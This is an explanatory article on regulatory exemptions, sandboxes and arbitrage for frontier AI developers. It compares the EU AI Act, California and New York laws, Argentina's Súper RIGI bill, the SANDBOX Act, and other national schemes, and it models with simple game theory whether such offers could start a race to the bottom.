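# Regulatory Exemptions for Frontier AI and the Risk of a Race to the Bottom

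## What exemptions, sandboxes and regulatory arbitrage are

A regulatory exemption is a legal decision that a rule will not apply to a firm, an activity or a zone, permanently or for a set time. Governments have used exemptions to attract ships, banks and factories, and some now offer them to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters expect exemptions to bring investment and help show which rules work. Critics fear that other governments will lower their own standards in response, leaving everyone with weaker protection than they wanted.

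Many exemptions serve purposes other than attracting companies. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI, and Article 2 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology, excludes systems that serve only military or national security purposes. The dispute is about exemptions that a government grants to attract a company and the data centres, jobs and tax revenue that might follow. The government offering such an exemption is the host jurisdiction. The developer's home state is the country where it is now based and whose law already binds it. An importing jurisdiction is a country whose people and firms use AI services from elsewhere, as most countries' do.

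Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have mostly used a rough measure of capability, the amount of computation that goes into training. California's law on frontier models, SB 53 (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above that threshold and around fifteen more within a factor of ten below it. A model can therefore be part of the frontier in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the law.

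### Arbitrage and the race to the bottom

Regulatory arbitrage is arranging where or how an activity is done so that a lighter rule applies, with little change to the activity itself. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), compares it to the way early sea merchants avoided a king's tax by docking with the same cargo a few miles further along the coast, under another ruler. His AI example is a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome and moves its development to a country without them. Marwala presents this as a risk and names no developer that has done it.

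Unlike arbitrage, which firms engage in, a race to the bottom takes place between governments. Competing jurisdictions successively cut their standards until all of them are below the level each would choose if the others held firm. For example, two countries might each want developers to test a new model for six months before release. One cuts the requirement to four months to attract a laboratory, the other responds by cutting its own to three, and eventually both require only one month. The laboratories are roughly where they started, and both governments wish they had stayed at six months.

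Under this definition, anyone who claims that AI exemptions have started a race needs to show that other governments cut their own standards in response to the first exemptions. One country with lax rules is not enough, and neither is a general loosening that governments want for their own reasons, such as finding that a rule did no good. Firms can also practise arbitrage for years without any government cutting a standard in response.

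### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which selected firms test products under relaxed rules or with guidance from the regulator. Richard Sentinella of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2015. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists later uses in transport, energy, telecommunications and health.

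Sentinella describes the usual sequence. A firm applies for relief from a rule, and the regulator weighs the product's benefits against the possible harm from relaxing the rule. The regulator may require data management and security measures before it grants relief. During the test, it sees far more of the firm's operations than usual, and afterwards it can use what it learned to decide whether to keep, change or drop the rule. The relief applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it, so the firm may still have to comply with other jurisdictions' laws.

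The EU version is fairly strict. Chapter VI of the AI Act defines the sandbox as "a controlled framework" in which a provider can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system. Under Article 57, the provider and the authority agree on a plan that runs for a limited time before the product reaches the market. The authority can suspend the test if a significant risk can't be effectively mitigated. A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it does to third parties. According to the European Parliament's summary of a recent amendment, member states have until 2 August 2027 to get at least one such sandbox running. The same amendment lets the EU's AI Office run a sandbox for the whole Union, with priority for small and medium-sized companies, so frontier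 developers are hardly the main audience.

Other programmes are also called sandboxes but work very differently. Singapore has offered participants grants and access to AI systems, but Sentinella finds it unclear whether they get any regulatory relief, since Singapore has no general AI law to exempt them from. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "sandbox" alone whether anyone has relaxed a safety rule.

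### Four forms of relief

In a waiver, the government lifts an existing duty for a particular firm, zone or period. The EU's suspension of fines inside a sandbox is a partial waiver, since the duty still applies but the usual penalty for breaking it does not.

A promise not to legislate changes no rules at first, but it has an effect later, when models have become more capable and the law has not changed. A host with no AI law has nothing to waive, so what it calls an exemption is usually a promise of this kind. The promise may be worth less than it appears, because a later legislature can often break it. Such a promise can also bind other lawmakers. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that in June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives published a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the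 development of AI models. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so its net effect on standards would depend on how those federal duties compared with the state laws they displaced.

Reduced liability means that a developer pays less, or nothing, when its model injures someone. This can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents even if no safety rule changes. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. A developer that must pay for the whole accident saves $20 million in expected damages, so it has good reason to take the precaution. If the law caps its liability at $100 million, it saves only $2 million, less than the precaution costs. Regulators might never notice that the developer skipped it. It therefore matters that Article 57 waives fines but not liability.

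Tax and permitting incentives, such as a tax holiday, a cheap lease or a faster grid connection, influence where a developer locates without changing what it must do to make its model safe or what it owes if the model does harm. Waivers, promises not to legislate and liability caps lower safety standards because each weakens one of those obligations, now or in future. A shortcut through environmental review may still lower environmental standards, and a subsidy can pull a developer into a country whose AI rules happen to be weak. Governments also often combine several of these measures in one package. But attracting a data centre with cheap electricity does not in itself give neighbouring countries a reason to test models less.

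### The duties that now exist

An exemption matters only where there is a duty to waive, and frontier developers still have few duties. The broadest are in the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three for every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. According to CSIS, these additional duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models.

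The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

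California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). It places the most duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

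New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act closely follows California's law, with the same computation and revenue thresholds, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, and CSIS notes that it requires outside evaluation, which California and New York do not. The United States has no such federal statute. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

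The California and New York laws do not set a safety standard that models must meet. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims. A waiver of SB 53 would therefore mainly deprive the public of information. It would also save the developer little. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. CSIS also points out that the state laws reflect what leading developers already do. If a frontier company values an exemption today, it more likely wants relief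 from the EU's rules, which a host outside the EU cannot grant, or protection against stricter laws that do not exist yet.

### Seat, staff, compute and customers

A developer can move some parts of its business to a friendlier country without moving the others. Its legal seat (where it is incorporated), its staff and its training compute (the data centres of specialised chips on which it builds its models) can each be in a different country. Its customers may be anywhere with an internet connection.

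Larkspur, a hypothetical large frontier developer, incorporates in an island state that has promised ten years without AI regulation. Its researchers work in San Francisco. It trains its models in a desert country that offers cheap power and a tax holiday, and it sells access to them in France and New York.

The island's promise governs very little of Larkspur's business. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, not where it is incorporated, so Larkspur still falls within the definition, and its San Francisco office gives California somebody to pursue. The desert country controls the building permits, the power supply and any rules it chooses to make about training. Larkspur's customers in France bring it under the EU AI Act, which applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is established. New York's law covers models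 "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and a large developer may not deploy one there without a current disclosure statement on file. Moving Larkspur's seat to another island would not affect the protection of customers in France or New York, and the company would have to give up its European sales to shed the EU's duties.

The customers' law has a gap before release, though. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the EU Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The gap is narrower for frontier models, because a provider must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and Article 55 extends to systemic risks that stem from development. But if Larkspur trained a model in the desert, used it only there and never offered it in Europe, the EU would have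 little basis for regulating it. The desert country's own rules, or its promise to have none, would then matter a great deal.

Shipping has established terms for this split. A ship's flag state is the country that registers it and has the primary duty to regulate it. A port state is any country whose port the ship enters, and it can inspect and detain the ship. Larkspur's island resembles a flag state, and France and New York resemble port states. The analogy is limited because a ship has to enter a port to unload, whereas an AI model can serve its customers from a data centre abroad.

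## What governments now offer AI developers

Argentina comes closest to Larkspur's island among the places now trying to attract AI developers. President Javier Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence." Most other governments offer narrower relief, usually from particular rules for a few years and under supervision.

### Argentina

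Milei's pitch relies on geography as well as ideology. ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) reports that Patagonia offers a cold climate to cool computers, wind and shale gas to power them, and open plains far from neighbours who might object to the noise. Milei and his aides have met the venture capitalist Peter Thiel and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

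The pledge is only a speech and does not bind any later president or Congress. A company planning a data centre that will run for decades would want a firmer commitment. The government hopes to provide one through a bill known as the Súper RIGI, which would offer incentives for projects of at least $1 billion in industries that are new to Argentina. The target sectors include AI, data centres and semiconductors, according to *Súper RIGI* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

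A qualifying project, such as a data centre, would pay 15% tax on its income instead of the standard 35%. News reports usually call this a cut from 25%, which is the rate under an older incentive scheme, the RIGI of 2024. The project would also pay lower social security contributions for new staff, import equipment duty-free, and could take disputes with the state to arbitration abroad. Some multinationals would save less. DLA Piper points out that the bill withdraws the income tax break wherever a foreign government would collect the difference under the global minimum tax.

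The bill also promises thirty years of stability in tax, customs, social security and currency rules, under Article 75 of the text that committees of the lower house approved in June 2026 (Cámara de Diputados, *Orden del Día Nº 149*, 2026). The article does not mention safety, so a future Congress could require developers to test models trained in Patagonia without breaking it, although an investor might still challenge the requirement in arbitration.

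Article 74 could hinder a safety regulator more directly. It gives each project the right to operate without interruption unless a court orders otherwise after the company has had a chance to defend itself. If officials learned that a model in training was dangerous, they would apparently have to win in court before they could stop the data centre. AAdeAA (2026), an association of Argentine environmental lawyers, lists this guarantee among the bill's main problems. The association also criticises a planned reform of company law that would give limited liability to companies run by AI. People injured by such a company could then usually recover no more than the company owned.

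The Argentine think tank Fundar (2026) objects that the scheme would create two sets of rules in Argentina for thirty years, one for companies in the scheme and one for everybody else. It expects the beneficiaries to lobby for an extension even after the economy has recovered. It also warns that companies may wait until they qualify to make investments they would have made anyway, which would make the scheme look more effective than it was.

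None of this is law yet. The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill after a debate in June 2026 in which the opposition criticised the text for not specifying which companies it was aimed at (La Nación, 2026). The bill then stalled in the Senate. In early September, according to M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026), the government conceded a minimum share for local suppliers and a requirement that large data centres have their own electrical substations. It still could not collect enough signatures to get the bill out of committee. *Patricia Bullrich encuentra obstáculos en el Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) explains that if the Senate passes an amended text, the Deputies will have to vote again. The government now wants the Senate to take up the bill in December, with the main sessions planned for the 14th to the 18th (ANDigital, *Presupuesto 2027, reforma electoral y RIGI*, 2026).

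Most AI investment in Argentina has so far not gone beyond plans. OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, announced a letter of intent in October 2025 for a data centre project worth up to $25 billion. Green Capital, a Polish energy company, plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but has yet to find a customer, and the power company Pampa Energía is looking for a developer to build one near its gas. ABC News reports that Argentina lags behind its neighbours in competing to become the region's data centre hub.

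The older RIGI suggests that money follows such offers slowly. By May 2026 the government had approved 16 projects worth about $30 billion, but net foreign currency inflows up to March came to $762 million, about 2.5% of that amount. DLA Piper attributes the gap to long construction times, which is plausible for pipelines and copper mines. It names projects in oil, gas, mining, steel, wind and solar power, fertiliser and transport, but no AI data centres.

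### The SANDBOX Act, step by step

The main federal proposal in the United States is the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025. It would let companies apply to have individual federal agency rules waived or modified if those rules stand in the way of an AI product. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the programme. The full text is in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation.

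Suppose a company wants to sell a driverless delivery van, but a transport rule requires controls for a human driver. The company applies to OSTP, naming the rule and explaining why it needs relief, what benefits it expects, what risks are foreseeable and how it would reduce them. It must also have a business that is incorporated or based mainly in the United States, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. The waiver is therefore partly a way to attract investment, and the bill lists new products, economic opportunities and jobs among the programme's purposes.

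OSTP has 14 days to pass the application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency then has 90 days to approve or refuse it, and can ask for 30 more. If the agency misses the deadline, the OSTP director presumes that it does not object. An agency that refuses must give its reasons and recommend any change to the plan that would satisfy it. The company then has 60 days to revise the application.

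If the agency still refuses, the company can appeal to the OSTP director, who has 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses the concerns" the agency raised. If the director decides it does, the director approves the waiver over the agency's objection. The company must then sign an agreement with both the director and the agency head before the waiver takes effect. The bill does not explain what happens if the agency head declines to sign. Even with an appeal, the process would take about seven months if the company appealed immediately and the agency asked for no extension.

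A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for ten years in all. The director must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and failed to correct the breach. The agency has no vote on renewals. During the waiver, the company has 72 hours to report any incident that harms a consumer's health or safety, causes economic damage or involves an unfair or deceptive practice. New York's RAISE Act gives frontier developers the same reporting deadline. The company must also report on risks and benefits near the start, middle and end of the period. If it breaks the agreement, it has 30 days to correct the problem before the director can revoke the waiver, and the director can extend that time.

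Consumers keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages or to ask a court for a remedy such as an injunction, and the company can still be prosecuted for any offence that the waiver does not name. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, adds that the programme could not waive federal statutes or state laws, which could limit the effect of some waivers. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce has asked for relief from the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles applicants to reasons, so a lender with a waiver of the agency's rule might still have to give them.

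OSTP could also apply for a waiver on its own initiative. If the agency agrees, or the director wins on appeal, other companies could apply to use the same waiver. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, which could turn temporary waivers into permanent law. Congress could adopt the list through a fast procedure that requires only majority votes and allows no filibuster in the Senate.

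The bill has made little visible progress. In May 2026, the latest action listed on LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2750*, was the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. Cruz chairs that committee, so its members' priorities probably don't fully explain the lack of progress.

### The argument over the override

Most of the opposition concerns OSTP's power over the agencies. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the bill uses innovation as cover for "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Soon after Cruz introduced the bill, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform made a similar complaint in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, arguing that OSTP could grant individual businesses nearly limitless exemptions with little oversight, and that such a system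 invites political favours. Dozens of public interest organisations have written to congressional leaders against the bill (Center for Progressive Reform, *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*). An opposition letter on the website of WGA, the screenwriters' union, adds that agencies must consult industry and technical experts but need not consult the people a waiver might put at risk.

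The text supports the charge of breadth. It defines an AI product as anything that "uses or contains, in whole or in part," an AI system, and the rule that a company wants waived need not be about AI. A manufacturer could add an AI feature to an ordinary appliance and apply for relief from a product rule if it could argue that the feature needed that relief. Kraus notes that the covered rules include practically every federal agency regulation, even those that Congress expressly told agencies to write.

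The override is also oddly designed. Kraus points out that OSTP could appeal against an agency's refusal of OSTP's own application and then approve the appeal. An office whose task under the programme is to promote AI would be judging safety objections from the agency with expertise in the subject. Courts might not provide much of a check either, because the bill's list of decisions that count as final for judicial review does not expressly include the director's ruling on an appeal, although a judge might still review it under general administrative law.

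Cruz made his case a year before the Center for American Progress published its report, and he does not appear to have answered the report directly. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he argues that the United States must lead in AI because a Chinese lead would risk "an order built on surveillance and coercion". He says the bill would give developers "room to create while still mitigating any health or consumer risks". The accompanying announcement describes OSTP as coordinating the agencies' evaluation of requests, which understates its power to overrule them.

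He could offer a better defence. A regulator gets much more blame for approving a product that hurts someone than for blocking a useful one, so it has reason to refuse too often. An appeal to someone outside the agency could correct for that. But that argument supports an independent reviewer with relevant expertise, and OSTP is part of the White House. Presuming consent when an agency misses its deadline would already deal with simple delay.

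The bill defines a "health and safety risk" as one that is "likely to cause" bodily harm, death or a substantial adverse effect on health. It defines economic damage as likely physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. Most worries about frontier AI, however, concern outcomes that are improbable but extremely bad. Suppose a product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths, but the accident is unlikely, so an agency would struggle to justify refusing a waiver on those grounds under the statute.

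### Utah and Texas

American states had sandboxes before Congress considered one. The Senate Commerce Committee credits Utah with the first sandbox open to all industries, in 2021. Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. These agreements can reduce fines or give a company time to correct a violation before it faces a penalty. As enacted, the law limited agreements to an initial term of 12 months, with one possible extension of the same length. State rules that an agreement does not mention still apply.

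Utah has used these agreements mainly for products that conflict with professional licensing rules. In January 2026, for example, the state announced one with Doctronic, whose AI system renews certain routine prescriptions, a task the law normally reserves for clinicians.

Texas created its sandbox in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or other authorisation it would normally need. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish the company for breaking a waived rule. They cannot waive the act's own prohibitions, which include developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves. The company must report every quarter on performance, risks and user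 feedback.

Neither state can suspend federal rules, but the SANDBOX Act would partly coordinate federal and state relief by directing OSTP to accept joint applications for both.

### The United Kingdom

Britain currently offers AI developers advice and may offer regulatory waivers later. In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab in which it could temporarily switch off or modify particular regulations while companies tested AI products under licence. It named health care, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing as possible starting points. It also proposed to exempt some protections from these changes, including fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property.

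The lab that opened in June 2026 only advises companies on how existing rules apply to their products. It cannot offer the waivers that made the original proposal attractive until Parliament passes the Regulating for Growth Bill, whose sandbox provisions would provide the power to relax rules. Britain also has no frontier AI statute like California's, so even a lab with full powers would mostly relax rules about medicines, vehicles and professional services.

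### The European Union

The EU AI Act exempts sandbox participants from its fines if they follow their sandbox plan in good faith, but it does not remove their duties or liability. If another regulator, such as a data protection authority, is actively involved in supervising the test, participants are also exempt from fines under the law that regulator enforces, on the same conditions.

Much of the benefit comes from the exit report that the authority writes at the end of the test, describing what the company did and learned. The bodies that later check the product must take this report positively into account, which could save months for a small medical software company that has never been through such a check. Article 58 requires the European Commission to set common rules for the sandboxes and makes entry free for small firms, apart from exceptional costs.

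Article 59 relaxes a more significant rule, European data protection law's general restriction on using personal data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Inside a sandbox, a developer may reuse such data to build AI systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, transport or energy. The developer may do so only if anonymous or synthetic data would not work, and must keep the personal data in an isolated environment and delete it when the project ends.

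National governments have been slow to set up these programmes. When Kraus wrote in January 2026, each member state had until August 2026 to have a sandbox running. The July 2026 amendment extended that deadline by a year.

### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. It would allow "data embassies", which are data centres on Saudi soil where another country's law governs the data. A foreign government could run one for its own use, with privileges like those of an embassy. A private operator could also host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia.

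This is hardly an exemption in the usual sense, since one country's law replaces another's. A German hospital might be more willing to store records in Riyadh if German law and courts still governed access to them, because the standard would be no less strict than at home.

The arrangement could work differently for a frontier developer. A company that trained a model in a hub under the law of a country with no duties on training would get Saudi electricity and land without being subject to Saudi or any other AI rules. This would depend on which foreign states Saudi Arabia signed agreements with, and on how far each agreement extended beyond data to model training.

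### The terms compared

Britain's advisory service does not relax any rules, and Saudi Arabia's draft would replace one legal system with another. Each of the other five schemes has a procedure for granting relief to individual companies or projects.

| | Argentina: Súper RIGI (bill) | United States: SANDBOX Act (bill) | Utah | Texas | EU: Articles 57 to 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it relaxes** | Taxes, import duties, currency controls | Federal agency rules and guidance | Penalties and other terms set by agreement | State licences and rules | Fines; some limits on reusing personal data |
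| **Who decides** | The scheme's national authority, within 90 working days | The agency, with appeal to OSTP | Office of AI Policy, after consulting agencies | Department of Information Resources, with the relevant agency | National authority or, for its own sandbox, the AI Office |
| **What it cannot waive** | Environmental permits | Statutes, state laws, consumers' rights to sue | Anything outside the agreement; federal law | The AI act's prohibitions; federal law | The Act's duties |
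| **Duration** | 30 years of stability | 2 years, renewable to 10 | 12 months, with one extension | Up to 36 months, longer for good cause | As the plan provides |
| **Liability to injured people** | Ordinary law | Existing claims for actual damages survive | Ordinary law, except for terms on restitution | No general immunity from private claims | Full liability for damage to third parties |
| **Reporting** | Changes to the investment plan | Incidents within 72 hours; periodic reports | As the agreement requires | Quarterly | Records of the test; exit report by the authority |
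| **Exit** | Voluntary after the minimum investment, or on payment of a fine | 30 days' notice to stop early; full compliance afterwards | Normal rules return | Normal rules return | Normal enforcement returns; the report helps with later checks |

Argentina's bill makes the longest commitment and requires companies to disclose almost nothing about what a project does with its computers. ABC News notes that they would not have to disclose their energy or water use. The sandboxes are shorter and require companies to tell regulators something about the risks. They are for people who want to use AI in a regulated trade, whereas Argentina wants to attract data centers where others might train AI models.

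### How much of this reaches frontier safety

None of the seven offers lifts a frontier safety duty that is now in force. Those duties come from the EU AI Act and from state laws such as California's SB 53. Argentina and Saudi Arabia cannot waive either. The SANDBOX Act does not affect state laws, and Utah and Texas can waive only their own rules. The EU's national sandboxes cover AI systems before they reach the market, while the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act apply to the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission enforces those duties itself.

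The company requests that Kraus describes also concern sector rules on using AI. When OSTP invited comments on which federal rules hinder AI, these requests covered credit decisions, the risk management guidance that banks follow, and transport rules written for human operators. Relaxing such rules could hurt or help borrowers and road users, but it would not change how carefully a developer tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

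Two of the offers could later affect frontier safety rules. Milei's pledge concerns laws that Argentina has not yet written, although it will last only as long as it has political support. The SANDBOX Act would cover almost any future rule from a federal agency. If Congress told an agency to write safety rules for frontier developers, a developer could apply for a waiver unless Congress excluded those rules from the Act. A ten-year waiver would span many generations of models.

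The proposals that would most directly affect existing duties on frontier developers come from the United States, where most of the leading developers already are, rather than from a country trying to lure them away. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year bar on enforcing certain state AI laws, and President Trump later ordered agencies to curb state laws that he thought would stifle innovation. The House draft of June 2026 would replace state duties on model development with federal ones. If standards for frontier AI fall in the next few years, the United States may well be the first to lower them.

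## The case that exemptions start a race to the bottom

Lowering US standards for frontier AI would start a race to the bottom only if other governments then lowered theirs. People who expect them to do so argue from each government's incentives, and this argument is much older than AI.

William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974 that American states were in a race to the bottom over company law. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law then governs what its managers owe its shareholders. Delaware relied on revenue from incorporations. Cary argued that it had therefore written its law to please managers, who have a large say in where a company incorporates, at the expense of shareholders. He wanted Congress to set federal standards.

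Scholars still disagree about whether he was right. Some think competition between states makes American company law good, and others doubt that the other states compete with Delaware at all. But one part of his argument also applies to AI. Most of the shareholders who lost out had no vote in Delaware, just as most of the people a frontier model might harm will have no vote in the country that exempts its developer.

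### A game between two countries

Suppose countries A and B both require developers to test their models before release, and each hosts one developer. If only one country exempts developers from the rule, the other country's developer moves there and takes investment worth s with it. Every exemption also causes expected harm h in each country, because people in both use the models. Let s be $5 billion and h be $2 billion.

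If country A alone grants an exemption, it gains 5 in investment and suffers 2 in harm, so it ends up at +3. Country B loses 5 in investment and suffers the same harm, so it ends up at −7. If both grant exemptions, neither developer has a reason to move, and each country suffers 2 in harm from each exemption, so it ends up at −4. If neither grants one, both stay at 0. The table lists A's result first.

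| | B keeps the rule | B exempts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 0, 0 | −7, +3 |
| **A exempts** | +3, −7 | −4, −4 |

Exempting leaves A better off by 3 whatever B does. If B keeps the rule, A gets +3 by exempting instead of 0. If B exempts, A gets −4 by exempting instead of −7. B's government is in the same position, so both exempt and end up at −4, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

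The result depends on s, the value of the investment. If s is only 1, A gets −1 by exempting alone, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both countries keep their rules. If B has already exempted, A gets −4 by following and −3 by keeping its rule. Each country therefore does better by keeping its rule, whatever the other does. Countries can compete for investment without starting a race if the investment is worth less to each than the harm its own exemption would do at home.

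A fuller version needs two more quantities. The host may learn something useful from supervising an exempt developer, worth l. It may also lose market access, worth m, if importing countries refuse or restrict models developed under the exemption. Whatever B does, exempting then changes A's result by s + l − h − m. The s appears in both cases because A either attracts B's developer or avoids losing its own. The harm from B's exemption drops out because A suffers it either way. Exempting therefore pays when

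**s + l > h + m**

With s at 5, h at 2 and l at 1, a country gains by exempting models until m reaches 4. Importing countries could stop this race by making exempt models hard enough to sell, even if they could do nothing else about the harm.

A government can satisfy this inequality without taking part in a race to the bottom. If both countries grant exemptions, each ends up with l − 2h − m. When l is 1 and neither loses market access, this is −3, so both are worse off than if neither had granted exemptions. If the learning were worth 5, each would end up with +1, and the exemptions would be good policy.

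Governments also deal with each other every year, which gives them some reason to keep their rules. If B in the simple game answered an exemption by exempting too, every year from then on, A would gain 3 in the first year and lose 4 in every later one. A would lose overall if it valued each year's result at more than three-sevenths, about 43%, of the previous year's. But B has to notice the exemption before it can respond, and it might not if A's regulator had quietly stopped enforcing the rule. A politician facing an election might also care very little about later years.

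These numbers are invented, and researchers have done little to develop more realistic ones for AI. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game theory paper about users, developers and regulators, acknowledges that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules, but leaves competition between regulatory blocs for future work.

### When the harm falls abroad

In the example, each exemption causes harm of 4, split evenly between the two countries. Suppose instead that only 0.5 falls on the country that grants it and 3.5 falls on the other. Then even a prize of 1 is enough to start a race, because each country gains 0.5 by exempting, whatever the other does. If both exempt, each still ends up at −4.

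Harm from frontier AI could easily be this lopsided. Argentina has less than 1% of the world's population. Suppose a model trained in Patagonia had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, spread evenly over the world's people. The expected harm would be $10 billion, but Argentina's share would be less than $100 million. A large data centre might well be worth more than that to the Argentine government.

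Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar problem among companies. Each laboratory in his model gains from reaching advanced AI sooner but bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe. With three laboratories racing, the most dangerous period of development lasts 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and the 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

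Gan also uses the model to separate the effect of the contest for commercial leadership from that of the shared risk. Removing the contest first eliminates over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. But the share depends on his assumptions. If he starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe and averages over the order in which he removes the two causes, the contest accounts for only 44% of the gap.

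Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. He models companies, not governments, but a country that kept its rule while others granted exemptions would face much the same problem.

### Competition and capture

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, examine how governments and companies behave strategically. They begin with a single country, where the government decides whether to regulate and companies then decide whether to comply or evade. If companies evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China over censorship.

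When other countries are involved, governments compete for AI companies, and the companies play them off against each other. In the process, a company may capture a regulator, meaning that the regulator comes to serve the company's interests instead of the public's. In the two-country game, a captured government counts all of s and ignores much of h, so it may grant an exemption that is bad for its own citizens even if no other country responds.

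Their example from outside AI is Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. They argue that these companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If that is right, Ireland in effect granted an exemption without changing the law. They also say that Mistral, a French AI developer, has partly succeeded in pushing EU regulation towards its own interests.

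In January 2025, President Trump issued an executive order rescinding several of his predecessor's AI safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues think companies may take it as an invitation to move operations to the United States, which would make it harder for other countries to keep strict rules.

Still, they expect "strategic fragmentation" rather than the same weak rules in every country. Governments would insist on their own rules for matters such as computing infrastructure and training data and cooperate selectively on the rest. Companies can exploit differences between countries' laws if governments tolerate them, but have to build separate products for separate markets if each government insists on its own rules everywhere. The three authors most fear that governments will harmonise their rules on terms that companies have pushed for.

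### Racing for the lead

Governments may want a technological lead over a rival even more than they want a data centre. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. A government that believes its national security depends on winning will put a very high value on s.

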